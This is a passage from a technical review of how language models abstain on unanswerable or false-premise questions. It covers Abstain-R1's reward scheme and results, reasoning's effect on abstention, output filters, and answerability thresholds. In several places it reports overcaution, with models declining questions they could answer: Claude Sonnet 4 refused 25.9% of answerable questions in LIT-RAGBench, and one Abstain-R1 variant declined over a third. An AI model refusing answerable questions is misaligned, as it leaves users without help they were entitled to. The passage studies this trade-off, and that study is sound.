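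For the last row, Li and Gu trained the model, without the instruction, to imitate a copy of itself that had the instruction. They used a single problem about a payphone call whose initial rate was missing. With Qwen3-4B, this problem gave an overall score of 86.6%, while six other unanswerable problems gave between 66.7% and 83.9%. The payphone result may therefore overstate what a developer could expect from one arbitrary example.

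Reasoning can also change the way a model fails. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) asked 27 models about items added to the video game Minecraft after the models' training data ended. One question was how much protection copper horse armor gives. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3 32B replied that no such item existed and so it gave no protection. *DeclineCraft* counts such a reply as a denial of the premise, not an abstention, because the model had no way of knowing whether the item existed.

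When the models had no documents to consult, turning on reasoning significantly lowered the correct abstention rate in 8 of the 13 models that allowed the comparison and raised it in none. Many of the lost abstentions became denials. The result changes if denials count as abstentions, so a broad definition of abstention like AbstentionBench's could hide these errors. Larger models answered more questions correctly but were no better at abstaining when they lacked the information.

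It may be possible to train models to reason without making them worse at abstaining. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that rewarding models for efficient reasoning made them better at abstaining when a task left out necessary information.

### Abstain-R1

Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, used reinforcement learning to teach a model with 3 billion parameters to decline unanswerable questions and explain what was missing. They first trained it on 4,600 worked examples, then on a mixture in which about 30% of the questions were unanswerable. Apart from a point for correct formatting, the rewards were:

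| Reply | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", with the right explanation | −1 | 1 |
| "I don't know", without it | −1 | 0.3 |

These rewards teach a model to detect unanswerable questions rather than to admit ignorance, because on an answerable question even a wrong answer scores higher than declining. If the model has no chance of guessing correctly, declining scores higher on average only when the probability that the question is unanswerable exceeds 50%, or 77% if the model can't explain why it is unanswerable. If the model is sure to be right whenever the question has an answer, these thresholds rise to 67% and 87%.

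The table shows results on Abstain-Test, which Liang and colleagues built mostly from parts of AbstentionBench.

| Model | Answerable: correct | Answerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined with right explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 3B model | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
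| Abstain-R1 without the −1 penalty | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.6% | 8.5% | 52.2% | 46.5% |

Abstain-R1 declined more unanswerable questions than the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Liang and colleagues conclude that it kept its performance on answerable questions, which is true compared with the original model. But a version trained without unanswerable questions got 10 points more of the answerable ones right. That version also gave more wrong answers, so its net score on answerable questions was 35.5, almost the same as Abstain-R1's 34.8. With a higher penalty for errors, Abstain-R1 would do better than that version on both kinds of question.

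Removing the −1 penalty made the model decline more than a third of the answerable questions. That version would still have the higher combined score, 64% to 63%, on an equal mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. Training produced a smaller improvement on Abstain-QA, a benchmark the researchers had not used in training, where the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined rose from 30.0% to 40.1%.

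### Combining an instruction with an external filter

*Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) combines an instruction to abstain with a filter outside the model. The filter averages three scores: agreement among three answers, stability when the question is reworded, and the share of the answer's words that appear in the source text. If the average is below 0.45, the system declines to answer.

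With GPT-4o, the combined system responded correctly to 98% of 50 test questions. It declined one of the ten answerable questions, a rate of 10%, but with so few questions the 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to about 45%. The correct response to the other 40 was to decline, so a system that declined everything would have scored 80%. The filter alone scored 82%, and the instruction alone scored 98%, the same as the two together.

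The filter failed mainly when two sources contradicted each other. GPT-4o picked one source's answer and repeated it consistently, and the filter let through 70% of these replies. Agreement and source overlap measure how well an answer is supported, but they can miss that another source supports a different answer.

A model that abstains when sources conflict can also decline questions it has enough evidence to answer. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 correctly abstained on every question with contradictory evidence but declined 25.9% of the questions that its documents answered. GPT-5 declined 6.5% of these answerable questions.

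### One threshold or two

A system could first check whether a question is answerable, then apply a confidence threshold to its answer. Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Answer Networks for SQuAD 2.0*, built an early system with separate parts for finding an answer and judging answerability. The alternative is to combine the two estimates into one score. If a is the probability that the question has an answer, and p is the probability that the model's answer is right if one exists, the break-even rule becomes

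a × p > L / (1 + L).

With L = 3, the threshold for answering is 75%. If a question is 90% likely to have an answer, and the model is 80% likely to reply correctly when it does, the combined score is 72%, which is below the threshold. The same question would pass if each estimate had its own 75% threshold. The combined score leads to better decisions if both estimates are accurate and every wrong answer carries the same penalty.

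However, the estimate of a depends on the mix of questions, just as precision does, so an operator who uses a combined score needs to calibrate it on a realistic mix. With separate thresholds, each kind of question keeps its own error rate when only the mix changes, but whether those rates are acceptable still depends on the mix.

Wagner compared these designs under two limits. The system was allowed to answer at most 15% of unanswerable questions and at most 50% of the answerable questions it would get wrong. With Llama-3.1-8B, a confidence threshold alone met both limits but kept only 5 of the 16 correct answers in the test set. Two thresholds kept 12, and a trained combination of the two scores kept 13. Both scores were clearly useful, but a difference of one answer doesn't show which way of combining them is better. Across 100 random divisions of the data, the two-threshold design met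 the limits on the calibration questions 68 times and kept 59% of the correct answers on average, less than the 75% in the main test.

An answerability check can also do more harm than good. On CREPE, a check designed to let through at most 15% of false-premise questions let Llama answer only 25% of the sound ones. If a quarter of users' questions have false premises, the check blocks about 56 sound questions and 23 false-premise questions out of every 100 asked. Assuming the model would have answered the sound questions correctly, the check is worthwhile only if a misleading answer does more than 2.4 times as much harm as a correct one does good.

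The main practical reason to keep the two estimates separate is that they call for different responses. The system should ask for a missing detail and correct a false premise. If the question has an answer that the model doesn't know, a search or a stronger model may find it. The system can't tell from a single low score which of these to do.
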